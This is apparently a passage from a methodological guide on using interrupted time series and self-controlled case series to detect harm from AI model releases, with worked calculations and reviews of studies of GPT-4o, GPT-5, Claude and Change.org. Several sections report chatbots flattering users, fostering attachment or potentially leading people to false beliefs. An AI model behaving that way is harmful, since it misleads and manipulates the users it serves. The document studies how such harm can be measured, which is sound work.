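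The choice of correction can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Turner and colleagues reanalysed a hospital study of bleach cleaning and infections with the bacterium *C. difficile*, which had 10 monthly data points before the change and 24 after. The estimated drop in infections hardly varied between methods, but its p-value ranged from 0.002 to 0.095. In a companion paper, *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) applied the methods to 190 published series. Pairs of methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4 to 25 per cent of series, depending on the pair.

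### Scattered counts and rare incidents

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, for instance because one viral post prompts several reports. Analysts measure this overdispersion as the ratio of the actual scatter around the fitted line to the expected scatter. The ratio should be near 1, and it is 0.91 in the worked chatbot example. *Volume and Structure of Maxillofacial Trauma Before, During, and After COVID-19 Restrictions*, a study of facial injuries, found a ratio of 1.76 and switched to a negative binomial model, which allows extra variance. Scaling up the standard errors is simpler. With a ratio of 1.76, scaling would widen the interval in the chatbot example from 0.84–1.50 to 0.77–1.64. In the Italian smoking study, it widened the interval from 0.864–0.925 to 0.839–0.953, which is nearly twice as wide, although Lopez Bernal and colleagues call the change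 marginal.

Many harms are so rare that most weeks have no incidents. Poisson regression can handle these zeros because it takes the logarithm of the expected count, not the observed one, but so few incidents provide little information. With one incident a week, and data from eight weeks before the release and four weeks after, the estimated rate ratio would have to exceed roughly 3.3 to exclude "no change", even if the analyst ignored the trend. Merging weeks into longer blocks reduces the zeros but adds no incidents, and a block that straddles the release mixes the two versions.

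### Rollouts, delayed harm and the choice of date

The step in the equation assumes that everyone changes version at once. If a share *s* of use has moved to a version with relative incidence θ, the expected ratio is 1 − *s* + *s*θ. If θ is 1.5, a four-week rollout that reaches 10, 25, 50 and then 100 per cent of users would give an average ratio of about 1.23 over those weeks. Bottomley, Scott and Isham (2019), in *Analysing Interrupted Time Series with a Control*, suggest giving the rollout its own term, so that the main step describes only the period of full use. Analysts can also leave the rollout weeks out. A company that logs the share of users on each version can do better by including that share in the analysis.

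The design also works best when harm follows exposure quickly or after a known lag. Heart attacks suited the smoking study because the acute risk from smoke fades soon after exposure ends, whereas lung cancer would have been a poor choice. Delusions that build up over weeks of conversation fall between the two. An analyst who expects a three-week build-up should fit a delayed step or a change of slope, and should choose the shape before looking at the outcome data. Choosing whichever shape fits best makes it more likely that random variation will be mistaken for an effect.

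Fixing the break date in advance also limits false alarms, because the analyst tests only one date. If an analyst tries twelve dates and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46 per cent if the tests are independent, and somewhat less for neighbouring dates that share data. Searching for the date is still useful as a check. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* fits a step at a date set beforehand and separately runs a joinpoint search, which looks for the dates where the trend bends and uses permutation tests to decide how many bends to accept. If a search on chatbot data placed the break three weeks before the release, the release would be a poor explanation. Dai and colleagues took a middle course in their forum study, allowing bends only at the twelve releases. This limits the search, but any bend the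 method finds will be labelled with a release.

Published studies often neglect autocorrelation and seasonality. Of 116 healthcare studies reviewed by Hudson, Fielding and Ramsay (2019), in *Methodology and reporting characteristics of studies using interrupted time series design*, 55 per cent considered autocorrelation and 24 per cent considered seasonality. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies*, a survey of research on drug use, found that only 14 of 149 studies dealt with autocorrelation, seasonality and non-stationarity (a drift in the series' basic properties over time). Papers also sometimes depart from their published protocols without explanation. Nguyen, Korevaar and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies in reporting of study design and analysis methods*, compared 44 protocols with the papers that followed. In 17 papers (39 per cent), the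 length of the series had changed in a way that could affect the result, and 13 of those gave no reason. A quarter had changed how they measured the effect, and none of them gave a reason. Some of the unexplained changes may have been sensible, but readers cannot tell which.

### When the old trend would not have continued

Interrupted time series analysis assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the release, and no data can confirm this. Bottomley and colleagues consider the assumption hard to justify in many studies, and it is probably even harder to justify for a product whose audience and features change every month.

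Rapid growth in use biases the estimated break when the analyst has no record of use. Suppose use of a young product grows by 5 per cent a week and the harm per user never changes. Incidents then follow an upward curve. If a straight line is fitted to the raw counts from the 26 weeks before a release and extended for four more, the actual counts exceed it by 14 per cent on average, so a harmless release looks harmful. On a logarithmic scale the curve becomes a straight line and the false step disappears, but only while growth continues at the same pace. If growth stops at the release, the extended line will be 22 per cent too high after four weeks and could hide a version that raised harm by a fifth. Including use in the equation solves both problems, but it doesn't help if new users are more vulnerable than existing ones.

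Seasonal changes can confound the estimate because companies release products at particular times of year. Lee and colleagues studied GPT-5, which came out in early August, a few weeks before many students went back to school. With only a summer of data before the release, no regression can separate the effect of the new version from that of the new school term. Whole years of data before and after the release would balance the seasons, as Bottomley and colleagues note, but few versions last that long.

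A second event in the same week is a worse problem, because the estimated step includes the effects of everything that happened that week. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* notes that a highly publicised incident often sets off several reforms at about the same time, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of any one of them. A company criticised over a death linked to its chatbot might release a new model, parental controls and a new crisis classifier within days, while the press coverage changes how many incidents people report.

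### Adding a series that did not get the update

A controlled interrupted time series adds a second series that went through the same events without the new version. If *g* stands for everything that affects both series in a given week, then

log(rate, updated) = a₁ + *g* + b₂ × after

log(rate, comparison) = a₂ + *g*

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *g*, whatever its shape, so the trend no longer has to be straight. Suppose a rival chatbot with steady use had 300 incidents in the first eight of the same twelve weeks and 172 in the last four, so its weekly rate rose by a factor of 1.15. The estimate for the updated product becomes 1.28 ÷ 1.15 = 1.12, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.43. This interval is somewhat narrower than the one based on the trend because it doesn't depend on extrapolating a line from eight points.

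The comparison series must be affected by the same outside events as the series being studied, and a close resemblance between the two does not guarantee this. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2018), in *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies of public health*, give the example of road casualties at night after an English region dimmed its street lights. Investigators had feared a rise, but casualties fell. The fall remained when they were compared with casualties in another region, chosen for its similar population and roads, but disappeared when they were compared with daytime casualties on the same roads. A local change, such as a new road layout or a change in how police recorded crashes, had probably reduced both the day and night figures, and comparison with another region could not detect it.

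For a chatbot, each possible comparison has its own blind spot.

| Comparison | Shared events it removes | Events it misses | How the release can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival product | Seasons, general news about chatbots | A new classifier or feature at the updating company | Users switch to the rival |
| The same product in a region without the update | Company-wide changes to features and classifiers | Local holidays, laws and news | Coverage of the release crosses borders |
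| Users in the same region who kept the old version | Most events of either kind | Changes in who belongs to each group | Users change plans or use two accounts |

In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used Australia as a comparison region. The petition site Change.org released its AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Before the release, petitions followed parallel trends in all four countries. With the tool, the median petition grew by about 54 words, or 49 per cent, relative to the Australian trend, but the share that attracted a comment did not clearly change. Corpus and colleagues dropped the 26 weeks in which the site had tested the tool on an unknown share of users. They also had to assume that people used outside tools such as ChatGPT equally in every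 country. This assumption is plausible for petitions but less so for a chatbot study in which the outside tool is the comparison.

The last column of the table describes contamination, in which the release changes the comparison series too. One source is users switching to the rival product. Suppose two products of equal size have 100 incidents each, and a new version of the first raises its rate by half. If people who account for a tenth of the first product's incidents switch to the rival, the first will have 135 incidents and the rival 110, so the true ratio of 1.5 shrinks to 1.23. The other source is shared news, which cancels out if it raises reporting by the same proportion in both series. But if journalists were already watching the updated product closely and neglecting the rival, a scandal might raise reporting by only 20 per cent for the updated product while doubling it for the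 rival. The ratio would then be 1.5 × 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.9, and a harmful version would appear to protect people.

Many studies add the comparison series to the regression as an explanatory variable. Bottomley and colleagues show that this removes only part of the confounding, because the series contains random noise as well as the shared trend and the regression therefore gives it too little weight. For counts, they instead put the comparison series in place of log(use), with standard errors that allow for the mismatch. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, simulated an event that affected both series at the moment of the intervention. Using the comparison as an explanatory variable left a bias of about half the true effect, roughly the same as using no comparison. Analysing the difference between the two series, with a flexible curve for time, was the most reliable approach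 overall, though its intervals were too narrow when autocorrelation was severe.

Manca and colleagues also checked how often a test detected that the two series had not been moving in parallel before the intervention. In noisy series of 24 points, it did so about a quarter of the time. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence that the series were parallel, and it cannot show whether they would have stayed parallel afterwards. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise giving equal prominence to the results with and without the comparison series. If an effect appears only when the comparison is added, the analyst should look for an event that affected the comparison series.

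### Updates only weeks apart

Published series are much longer than the life of most AI versions. *Inhaled corticosteroids for COVID-19*, a study of weekly prescribing, used 70 weeks of data before the change and 39 after. If an analyst had four weeks of data on each side of a release and 60 incidents a week, the estimated rise would have to exceed 44 per cent to rule out no change. The analyst also could not detect or correct for autocorrelation.

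Analysing many releases together lowers the threshold for a single step. If a company replaces its model every four weeks for 48 weeks, and one regression fits a common trend with a separate step for each release, the threshold falls from 44 to 25 per cent. This assumes that the underlying trend stayed the same all year. An analyst can also average the steps to estimate whether updates tend to raise harm, but the average could hide a single bad version.

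Delayed harm is harder to correct for, because some incidents caused by one version are counted under the next. If every incident follows exposure by two weeks and versions last four weeks, half of a harmful version's excess appears under its successor. A version with a true ratio of 1.5 and a harmless one after it would both show 1.25, and the regression would show no step between them. More data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. The design suits a large, isolated release followed by months of stability, with harm that appears within days.

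The April 2025 update to GPT-4o lacked that stability. HH ran with its original prompt for only three days, less than half of one weekly point, so a true ratio of 1.5 would have raised that point by only 21 per cent. Daily counts would separate those days from the rest, but the three days ran from Friday to Sunday and should be compared with other weekends. GG had been in use for only about four weekends, the last of which was Easter.

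## What time series around real model releases have shown

Most published time series around AI releases track what people write to chatbots or about them. Researchers can collect large amounts of this text, with dates, over a year or more, which gives them the long baseline that HH did not allow.

AI companies release models so often that a plot showing a surge near a release is weak evidence that the release caused it. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), a study of 38,277 posts, reports that a surge in posts "aligns closely with major model releases" and names four models from three companies. If the leading companies together released one major model a month, windows of two weeks on either side of each release would cover about 92 per cent of the year, so almost any surge would fall near a release.

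A stricter approach is to fix the comparison in advance. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares the mood of Reddit posts about a company's models over equal periods before and after each release. This avoids searching for a matching date but doesn't account for existing trends.

### A rise in Claude conversations that could mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, in which Claude might lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which was the most common severe form.

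Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers measured the trend in interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025 and classified them all with the same system. The share with moderate or severe potential stayed below 10 per cent but rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in late May.

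The increase could have come from a change in what people talked about. Suppose 20 per cent of rated conversations about relationships and health are flagged, and 2 per cent of all others. If conversations about relationships and health grow from a tenth to a fifth of the total, the overall share flagged rises from 3.8 to 5.6 per cent, even though Claude behaves exactly as before. Sharma and colleagues therefore tracked the six topics with the highest rates. All six became more common, but the rates within them also rose, so the change in topics cannot account for the whole increase. People could still have brought more serious problems within each topic, for instance by asking whether to leave a partner instead of how to word a message.

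Sharma and colleagues also note that the increase was spread over several months rather than appearing as a step at the release. They take this as a sign that the release alone cannot fully explain it. That inference is reasonable if most users moved to the new models at once. If they moved slowly, a harmful release would also produce a gradual rise. The gradual rise is therefore evidence against a sudden effect on all users, but much weaker evidence about whether the new models were worse.

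The strongest rival explanation is a change in who gives feedback. Signs of vulnerability among the users also increased substantially. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that people's lives had become so much harder, but they cannot tell whether users had grown more willing to disclose problems or whether more vulnerable users had begun to leave ratings. They also point out that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complain about them. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are flagged and another 400 are complaints about errors, halving the complaints leaves 50 flagged conversations out of 800. The flagged share rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent with no increase in troubling conversations. Because a new model would cause the drop in complaints, this artefact would also appear at the release date, so even a perfectly sharp step would not rule it out.

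A model identifier on every rated conversation would help test these explanations. If the rate also rose among people still using an older model, the cause would probably be a change in the users or the feedback, though people who stay with an old model may differ from those who switch. A stored sample of unrated conversations from each month would show whether the people leaving ratings had become less typical. Sharma and colleagues lacked such records, and they say their data do not support attributing the trend to any specific model version.

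The outcome is a judgment about what a conversation could do to someone. Sharma and colleagues separately searched for signs that a conversation had actually had that effect, such as users who sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". These signs were very rare, but they became more common in the summer of 2025 and less common at the end of the period. The method can miss people who regret something later, or who never realise that they were misled.

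User ratings are an even worse measure of harm. Conversations flagged for disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A company that tracked only user ratings could mistake this kind of harm for an improvement.

### Posts about therapy and companionship after GPT-4o

Dai and colleagues built a three-year series from posts on the main ChatGPT forum. They used a program to find recurring topics, kept 86, and had a language model label each post. For each topic, they calculated the daily share of posts, smoothed it with a 30-day rolling average, and fitted a line with up to twelve bends. To check how stable the bends were, they repeated the fit on 100 resampled sets of posts and kept each bend that appeared in at least half of the fits.

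| Topic | Share of posts, January 2023 | Later share | Stable bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (peak, April 2025) | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 |
| AI consciousness | 1.5% | 2.8% (peak, April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode, 30 July 2024 |
| Naming ChatGPT | 0.5% | 1.4% (peak, April 2025) | None |
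| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% (November 2025) | None |

The 2,253 posts about therapy came from 2,052 users, and the 2,926 about companionship came from 2,665, so the results do not come from a small group of enthusiasts. Because only 364 posts had both labels, the two topics provide largely separate evidence of a change in the forum.

A drop in posts on other subjects is also unlikely to explain the rise. If the number of therapy posts had stayed the same, posts on other subjects would have had to fall by 77 per cent to raise the therapy share from 0.7 to 3.0 per cent. Dai and colleagues found that the total number of posts did not follow the trends in these topics.

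It is harder to say that GPT-4o caused the bend. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024, a few weeks before GPT-4o, and a chatbot that remembers personal details could plausibly encourage attachment whichever model writes its replies. A 30-day average blurs two events that close together. Resampling the posts can't separate them, because it tests whether the bend depends on particular posts, and any change the memory feature made to what people wrote about in May 2024 would be present in every resampled set. Dai and colleagues give the memory feature as one reason for not making formal causal claims. Records of which accounts had memory switched on, and which model answered them, would separate the two explanations better than more forum posts could.

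People's willingness to post may also have changed. Dai and colleagues treat a post as a sign of what someone thinks is worth sharing. Once a few people have described using ChatGPT as a therapist and received sympathetic replies, others may post about doing so even if they use it no more than before. In the formula for reported incidents, this would be a change in reporting, not in use or in harm per unit of use. A monthly count of therapy-like conversations in OpenAI's logs would show whether use had changed too.

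Many of the posts also describe benefits. Of the posts about therapy that did not also mention companionship, 20 per cent had the label "personal stories about positive impact", compared with 1.8 per cent of all posts. A rise in the topic therefore includes posts by people who felt that ChatGPT had helped them through a bad time. Some of them may have been mistaken, but the series cannot show how many.

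The topics of companionship, AI consciousness and the naming of ChatGPT all peaked in April 2025, the month in which OpenAI released and withdrew HH. The peak is consistent with a flattering model encouraging attachment, but most of April had passed before HH's release, so if a version raised the monthly figures, GG is more likely to be the cause. Users who complained or joked about the chatbot's new personality may also have raised them.

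### Could anyone have noticed by October 2024?

Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring method, PuLSE, to find out how early someone could have spotted the trend. An ordinary significance test gives too many false alarms if an analyst repeats it every day and stops at the first positive result. PuLSE uses sequential tests, which keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however long the monitoring lasts. The researchers set this limit at 10 per cent and tested whether a topic had grown by more than 5 per cent compared with its past level.

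When run on the old posts in date order, the method raised its first alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, five and a half months after GPT-4o's release and six months before OpenAI withdrew HH. Dai and colleagues say this was months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. Their timeline slightly complicates that claim, because OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o already discussed emotional reliance and mentioned users whose language suggested they were forming a bond with the model.

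The October date also depends on hindsight, because Dai and colleagues chose the therapy-related topics by hand when they already knew that therapy had become important. Tests using topic definitions learned from the forum's first 16 weeks never raised an alert, because those definitions did not capture later posts about therapy well enough. Someone monitoring the forum in 2024 would have needed good definitions and a reason to watch this topic among dozens of others. A topic about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and it is unclear whether anyone would have treated that alert as a warning.

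An alert of this kind shows that a topic has grown but doesn't test any explanation for the growth, so it is a sensible reason to investigate. A company that received it in October 2024 could have searched its own conversations for signs of harm while the relevant logs still existed.

### The forum for people with AI partners after GPT-5

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on the main ChatGPT forum from 7 to 14 August, about five times the usual daily rate. Of these, 1,332 complained about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations, and at least 406 of those complaints involved emotional attachment or support.

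Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, mostly from X. Expressions of attachment appeared in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. One Japanese user wrote of crying all morning. Naito searched for terms such as "4o", which selects people who cared about the old model. The sample also had no posts from before the change. The percentages therefore describe the people who reacted and don't measure how common such distress was among all users.

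There is little doubt that the release caused these complaints, because the people complaining said so. They were mourning the loss of GPT-4o, which is different from being hurt by something GPT-5 wrote. A study that attributed every crisis after 7 August to GPT-5 would mix the two. The distinction matters for a rollback, because bringing back the old model could relieve the grief even if its replies were more dangerous.

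Lee and colleagues looked for a longer effect on the forum for people with AI partners, using 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments. They scored the words in each text for valence (how pleasant they are) and dominance (how much control they suggest), then fitted an interrupted time series to the daily averages. Valence was rising by 0.00017 a day before the release and fell by 0.00033 a day afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, that change puts valence 0.05 below its old trend after 100 days. Dominance went from rising by 0.00004 a day to falling by 0.00015 a day.

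The immediate change in sentiment was small, which counts somewhat against the idea that GPT-5 itself worsened sentiment, since its replies were different from the first day. A slow decline could reflect growing disappointment, but it could also come from something that happened later, such as the rerouting of sensitive conversations, which OpenAI confirmed in September. Of the 20 discussion topics that Lee and colleagues identified, the one about automatic rerouting to safety models had the least pleasant language. If rerouting lowered average sentiment from September onwards, a model with a single break in August would show this as a change of slope after GPT-5. Adding a second break at the start of rerouting would be a simple first test, though dated routing records for the people who posted would allow a better one.

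Naito raises a more general version of this problem. OpenAI kept changing GPT-5's system prompt and settings without public documentation, so a series that runs for weeks mixes reactions to several versions. Naito therefore stopped after 48 hours, but still had to assume that the system stayed the same for those two days, because no outsider could confirm it without a version identifier.

The way Lee and colleagues gathered the posts could also have produced part of the change. Reddit returned at most 1,000 posts for each request, so they took the highest-rated and the newest posts, then added other posts and comments from the users they had found. They collected the data in autumn 2025, when the newest posts would all have come from after the release, so the sample from earlier months probably contains a larger share of highly rated posts. A popular picture of someone's companion is likely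 to be more cheerful than an ordinary question about a malfunction, so this difference may have contributed to the drop of about 0.7 standard deviations in the share of creative and celebratory posts. Repeating the analysis on a complete archive of the forum would remove this doubt.

The forum's average sentiment also depends on the mix of topics. Posts about model changes used much less pleasant language than other posts, and their share grew by about 0.09 percentage points a day after the release. The average could therefore fall because people discussed updates more often, even if nobody became unhappier about their relationship.

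Lee and colleagues call the jump in talk about model changes "not causal", but then argue that the other changes over time are "likely to be caused by the intervention". The first point is weak support for the second, because a new model naturally makes people talk about new models, and that doesn't explain why the forum's language was gloomier in October. Their interviews are better evidence that the update upset people, since participants described what had changed in their companions and how they tried to restore them. Some participants preferred GPT-5, including one who found it "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

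### Petitions: when a comparison country changed the answer

None of the chatbot time series had a comparison group that did not receive the release. The petition study by Corpus and colleagues did, and it shows how much such a group can matter. It examined access to an AI writing tool rather than a change of version, and it used ordinary measures of success, namely whether a petition received a comment within 30 days and whether it reached ten signatures.

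Besides their main analysis, Corpus and colleagues ran an interrupted time series with a break in April 2023, when Change.org began testing the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada. Both measures of success seemed to trend upwards in these countries after that date. An analyst with data from only these countries could have concluded that the tool helped petitions, but the trend also turned upwards in countries without the tool, so something else was probably responsible. By contrast, trends in the petitions' length, vocabulary and reading level rose in the countries with the tool and showed no such increase in the others.

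The main analysis uses the eleven weeks before Australia got the tool. Over that period, the share of petitions that received a comment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to Australia, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. The tool probably did not improve this outcome by much and may have made it worse. The time series starts with the test period, which the main analysis leaves out, but once the countries without the tool are included, both are evidence against a benefit.

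The strongest rival explanation is an event that affected only Australian petitions. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, early in the eleven weeks, and political excitement could have brought its petitions more comments than usual, making the other three countries look worse by comparison. Corpus and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a weighted mixture of Australia, New Zealand and India as the comparison, which makes a purely Australian explanation less likely. Daily counts of visitors to petitions in each country would test the referendum explanation more directly.

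Corpus and colleagues then followed 4,611 people who had written at least two petitions. The second petition was 39 per cent longer than the first among people who gained access to the tool between the two, but only 6 or 7 per cent longer among those who had access both times or neither time. For petition length, comparing the same people before and after therefore gave much the same result as comparing countries.

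The same method's results on petition success are easier to misread. Second petitions had lower odds of receiving a comment than first petitions in every group. The odds were 25 per cent lower among people who gained access to the tool, 18 per cent lower among people who never had it, and 34 per cent lower among people who had it both times. The decline among people who gained access therefore doesn't by itself show that the tool did harm. Corpus and colleagues attribute the general decline to regression to the mean: people are more likely to return after an unusually successful first attempt, and their next attempt tends to be closer to average.

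They still conclude that access to the tool is associated with worse outcomes among repeat writers, because the decline was statistically significant for those who gained access and not for those who never had it. This comparison does not support the conclusion, because the two declines did not differ significantly from each other. The ratio of their odds ratios is 0.754 ÷ 0.825 = 0.91, with an approximate 95 per cent interval of 0.72 to 1.16. Comparing people with themselves removed fixed differences in skill but could not remove the effect of writing a second petition.

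The petition data also include one real model change, in mid-2024, when Change.org briefly switched its tool to a different language model and petitions became noticeably shorter. All four countries had the tool by then, so there was no comparison group. The new model is still a fairly convincing explanation because the tool writes much of the text, so a different model can change petitions the day it is introduced. The number of comments depends on readers, how widely the writer shares the petition and other news. Harm to a chatbot user is more like the number of comments than petition length, because many other things can affect the outcome after the model replies.

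### Crashes after driver-assistance updates

Driver-assistance software can be used to study physical harm because a crash has a precise time and place, and the manufacturer can establish which software the car was running. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to update Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, with additional warnings and controls to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and the results of its own preliminary tests.

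Crashes after an update are a good reason to investigate the remedy. They show that the danger remains, but not whether the update reduced it. To find out, the regulator needs the number of miles driven with Autopilot on before and after each car received the update. The strongest alternative explanation for any fall in crashes is that drivers used Autopilot less because the new warnings irritated them.

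The update's effect on safety also depends on how often drivers crashed during the miles they drove without assistance instead. A count restricted to crashes with Autopilot on would miss those crashes. The better outcome measure is all crashes in the cars concerned, with the miles driven in each mode recorded separately.

Some cars with the update installed may not have used the stricter settings, because part of Tesla's remedy required owners to opt in and drivers could reverse it. If cautious owners were more likely to accept those settings, their cars would have had fewer crashes than other people's even without them. A usable record would list the software version and settings for every trip, and the date of each change. Researchers could then compare crash rates in the same car under the old and new software.

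## The self-controlled case series: the model and a worked calculation

A self-controlled case series studies people who had an incident and tests whether their incidents cluster in the time when the suspected version was serving them. The method comes from vaccine safety. *Self-Controlled Case Series Studies* (Farrington, Whitaker and Weldeselassie, 2018) describes a meeting in London in 1992 about whether one type of measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine was causing meningitis. The group had records of 27 children with laboratory-confirmed meningitis who had received the vaccine in their second year of life. In 13 of them, the illness began 15 to 35 days after the injection. Those 21 days are about 6 per cent of a year, so only one or two cases would be expected in them by chance.

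The group could see the cluster but had no ready way to measure its strength. The illness was too rare to study by following healthy children until some fell ill, and it was hard to choose healthy children for comparison because it was unclear exactly which population the patients came from. Farrington (1995), in *Relative incidence estimation from case series for vaccine safety evaluation*, worked out how to estimate the relative incidence from the sick children alone. The method also removes the effect of fixed differences between people, which is now often the main reason for using it.

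### From a personal rate to the likelihood

Suppose a person averages *a* incidents per day under the old version and *a*θ under the suspected one, where θ is the relative incidence. During the observation period, the old version serves this person for *u* days (unexposed time) and the suspected version for *v* days (exposed time). If incidents follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at these rates, the expected numbers of incidents are *au* in unexposed time and *a*θ*v* in exposed time.

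The probability of one incident in exposed time and none in unexposed time is

*a*θ*v* × exp(−*a*θ*v* − *au*)

The probability of exactly one incident at any time in the observation period is

(*a*θ*v* + *au*) × exp(−*a*θ*v* − *au*)

The next step is to condition on the person's total, which means taking it as given that there was one incident and asking only when it happened. Dividing the first probability by the second does this. The exponentials cancel, and so does *a*, leaving

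*p* = θ*v* ÷ (θ*v* + *u*)

A man whose history of mania makes a crisis fifty times as likely has the same *p* as anyone else with the same exposed and unexposed days. If he has *n* incidents, *x* of them in exposed time, he contributes *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ, apart from a constant that does not involve θ. The likelihood is the product of these contributions:

L(θ) = product over all people of *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ

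The estimate is the value of θ that makes this product largest, and therefore makes the recorded timing of the incidents most probable.

For a person with no incidents, *x* and *n* are both 0, so the contribution is 1 whatever θ is. Such people can help to show how common the harm is, but they have no incident whose timing could be evidence for or against the new version. Leaving them out can save a lot of work. Farrington and colleagues compare two studies of fever convulsions after MMR vaccination. One followed 679,942 American children and found a relative incidence of 2.83 (95 per cent interval 1.44 to 5.55). The other used only 952 British children who had had convulsions and found 3.04 (2.27 to 4.07). The smaller study was more precise because it included more convulsions, 1,062 against 487.

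A company studying a chatbot would likewise have to link version histories to medical records only for people who came to harm.

A study of influenza vaccine and asthma attacks shows how much it can matter that *a* cancels. Among 70,753 American children with asthma, attacks were 3.29 times as frequent in the two weeks after vaccination as in unvaccinated time. Adjusting for age, earlier treatment and other signs of severity reduced the ratio to 1.39, still statistically significant. A case series of the 2,075 children who had attacks gave a ratio of 0.98. This is probably because children with worse asthma were more likely to get the vaccine, and the recorded signs of severity captured only part of the difference.

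### A faulty update that lasts four days

Suppose that a company serves a faulty update to all its users for 4 days of a 60-day observation period. Hospitals record 120 crises, each in a different person, with 16 in the 4 exposed days and 104 in the other 56. If the update had no effect, about 8 of the 120 would fall in the exposed days. Since everyone has the same *v* and *u*, the likelihood is

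L(θ) = (4θ ÷ (4θ + 56))¹⁶ × (56 ÷ (4θ + 56))¹⁰⁴

It is largest when *p* equals the observed share, 16 ÷ 120, which gives

θ = (16 ÷ 4) ÷ (104 ÷ 56) = 2.15

Compared with θ = 1, the recorded split is about 29 times as probable if θ is 2.15 and about 13 times as probable if θ is 1.5 or 3, so the data do not narrow θ down very far. The standard error of log θ is √(1/16 + 1/104) = 0.269, and the 95 per cent interval for θ runs from 1.27 to 3.65.

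Now suppose that people used the chatbot 1.5 times as much on the exposed days. In terms of use, the 4 days then count as 6, and

θ per unit of use = (16 ÷ 6) ÷ (104 ÷ 56) = 1.44

The interval becomes 0.85 to 2.43, which now includes 1, or no change. If a public holiday or a news story brought the extra use, 1.44 is the better estimate of the update's effect. If the update itself kept people talking for longer, 2.15 is better, because it includes the harm done in the extra hours. We can't tell from the incident counts which of these happened, but we might from evidence on why use rose, such as an A/B test in which the updated version lengthened conversations.

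The correction also assumes that harm is proportional to use and that the 120 people increased their use by as much as everyone else. Using each person's own hours would be safer than using an average. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) tracks each agent by the number of tasks it has completed instead of by days, because agents built on faster models do more work in the same time.

A study of a four-day exposure needs many incidents. *The methodology of self-controlled case series studies* (Whitaker, Hocine and Farrington, 2009) gives a formula for the number. With 4 exposed days out of 60, and everyone exposed, a study needs about 60 incidents for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true ratio of 3, about 190 for a ratio of 2, and about 630 for a ratio of 1.5. A study with 120 incidents would therefore often miss an update that doubled the rate.

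Everyone in this example has the same exposed days, so the daily totals alone would give the same estimate of 2.15. Farrington and colleagues show that, in this situation, a study of the whole population would also give the same estimate and standard error. Individual records improve on the totals when people were exposed for different lengths of time or on different dates.

### Calendar time and age

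So far the model assumes that a person's underlying rate stays constant for the whole observation period. To relax this, the analyst divides the calendar into blocks, such as weeks, and gives each block its own multiplier *g*. The probability that an incident falls in a particular stretch of time is then

(days × *g* × θ if exposed) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all of the person's stretches)

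The calculation estimates *g* and θ together, which is possible only if some people were exposed while others were not. In this invented example, one group of users gets a new version in week 1 and then goes back to the old version, and a second group gets the new version in week 2.

| Group | Incidents in week 1 | Incidents in week 2 | Exposed ÷ unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 (exposed) | 40 | 0.75 |
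| Second | 10 | 30 (exposed) | 3.00 |

Without calendar terms, the model compares 60 exposed incidents with 50 unexposed ones and estimates θ as 1.2. But something else doubled everyone's rate in week 2. That doubling halves the ratio in the first group and doubles it in the second, so the two errors cancel in the geometric mean of the ratios, √(0.75 × 3.00) = 1.5. A model with a term for week 2 also estimates θ as 1.5, with *g* = 2.

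*The Symmetric Pair Matching Design* (Denz, Saatkamp and colleagues, 2026) bases a method on this cancellation. The method pairs people exposed at different times, so that each serves as the other's comparison on both dates. The analyst doesn't have to choose a shape for the time trend, whereas a standard case series needs either blocks or a smooth curve with settings to choose. In the paper's simulations, the method gave unbiased estimates even when both exposure and outcome rose and fell over time. It assumes that the trend is the same for everyone, and it cannot use pairs whose exposed periods overlap. If every user gets the update on the same four days, there are no usable pairs. Calendar terms also fail in that case, because *g* for those days is always multiplied by θ, so the two cannot be separated.

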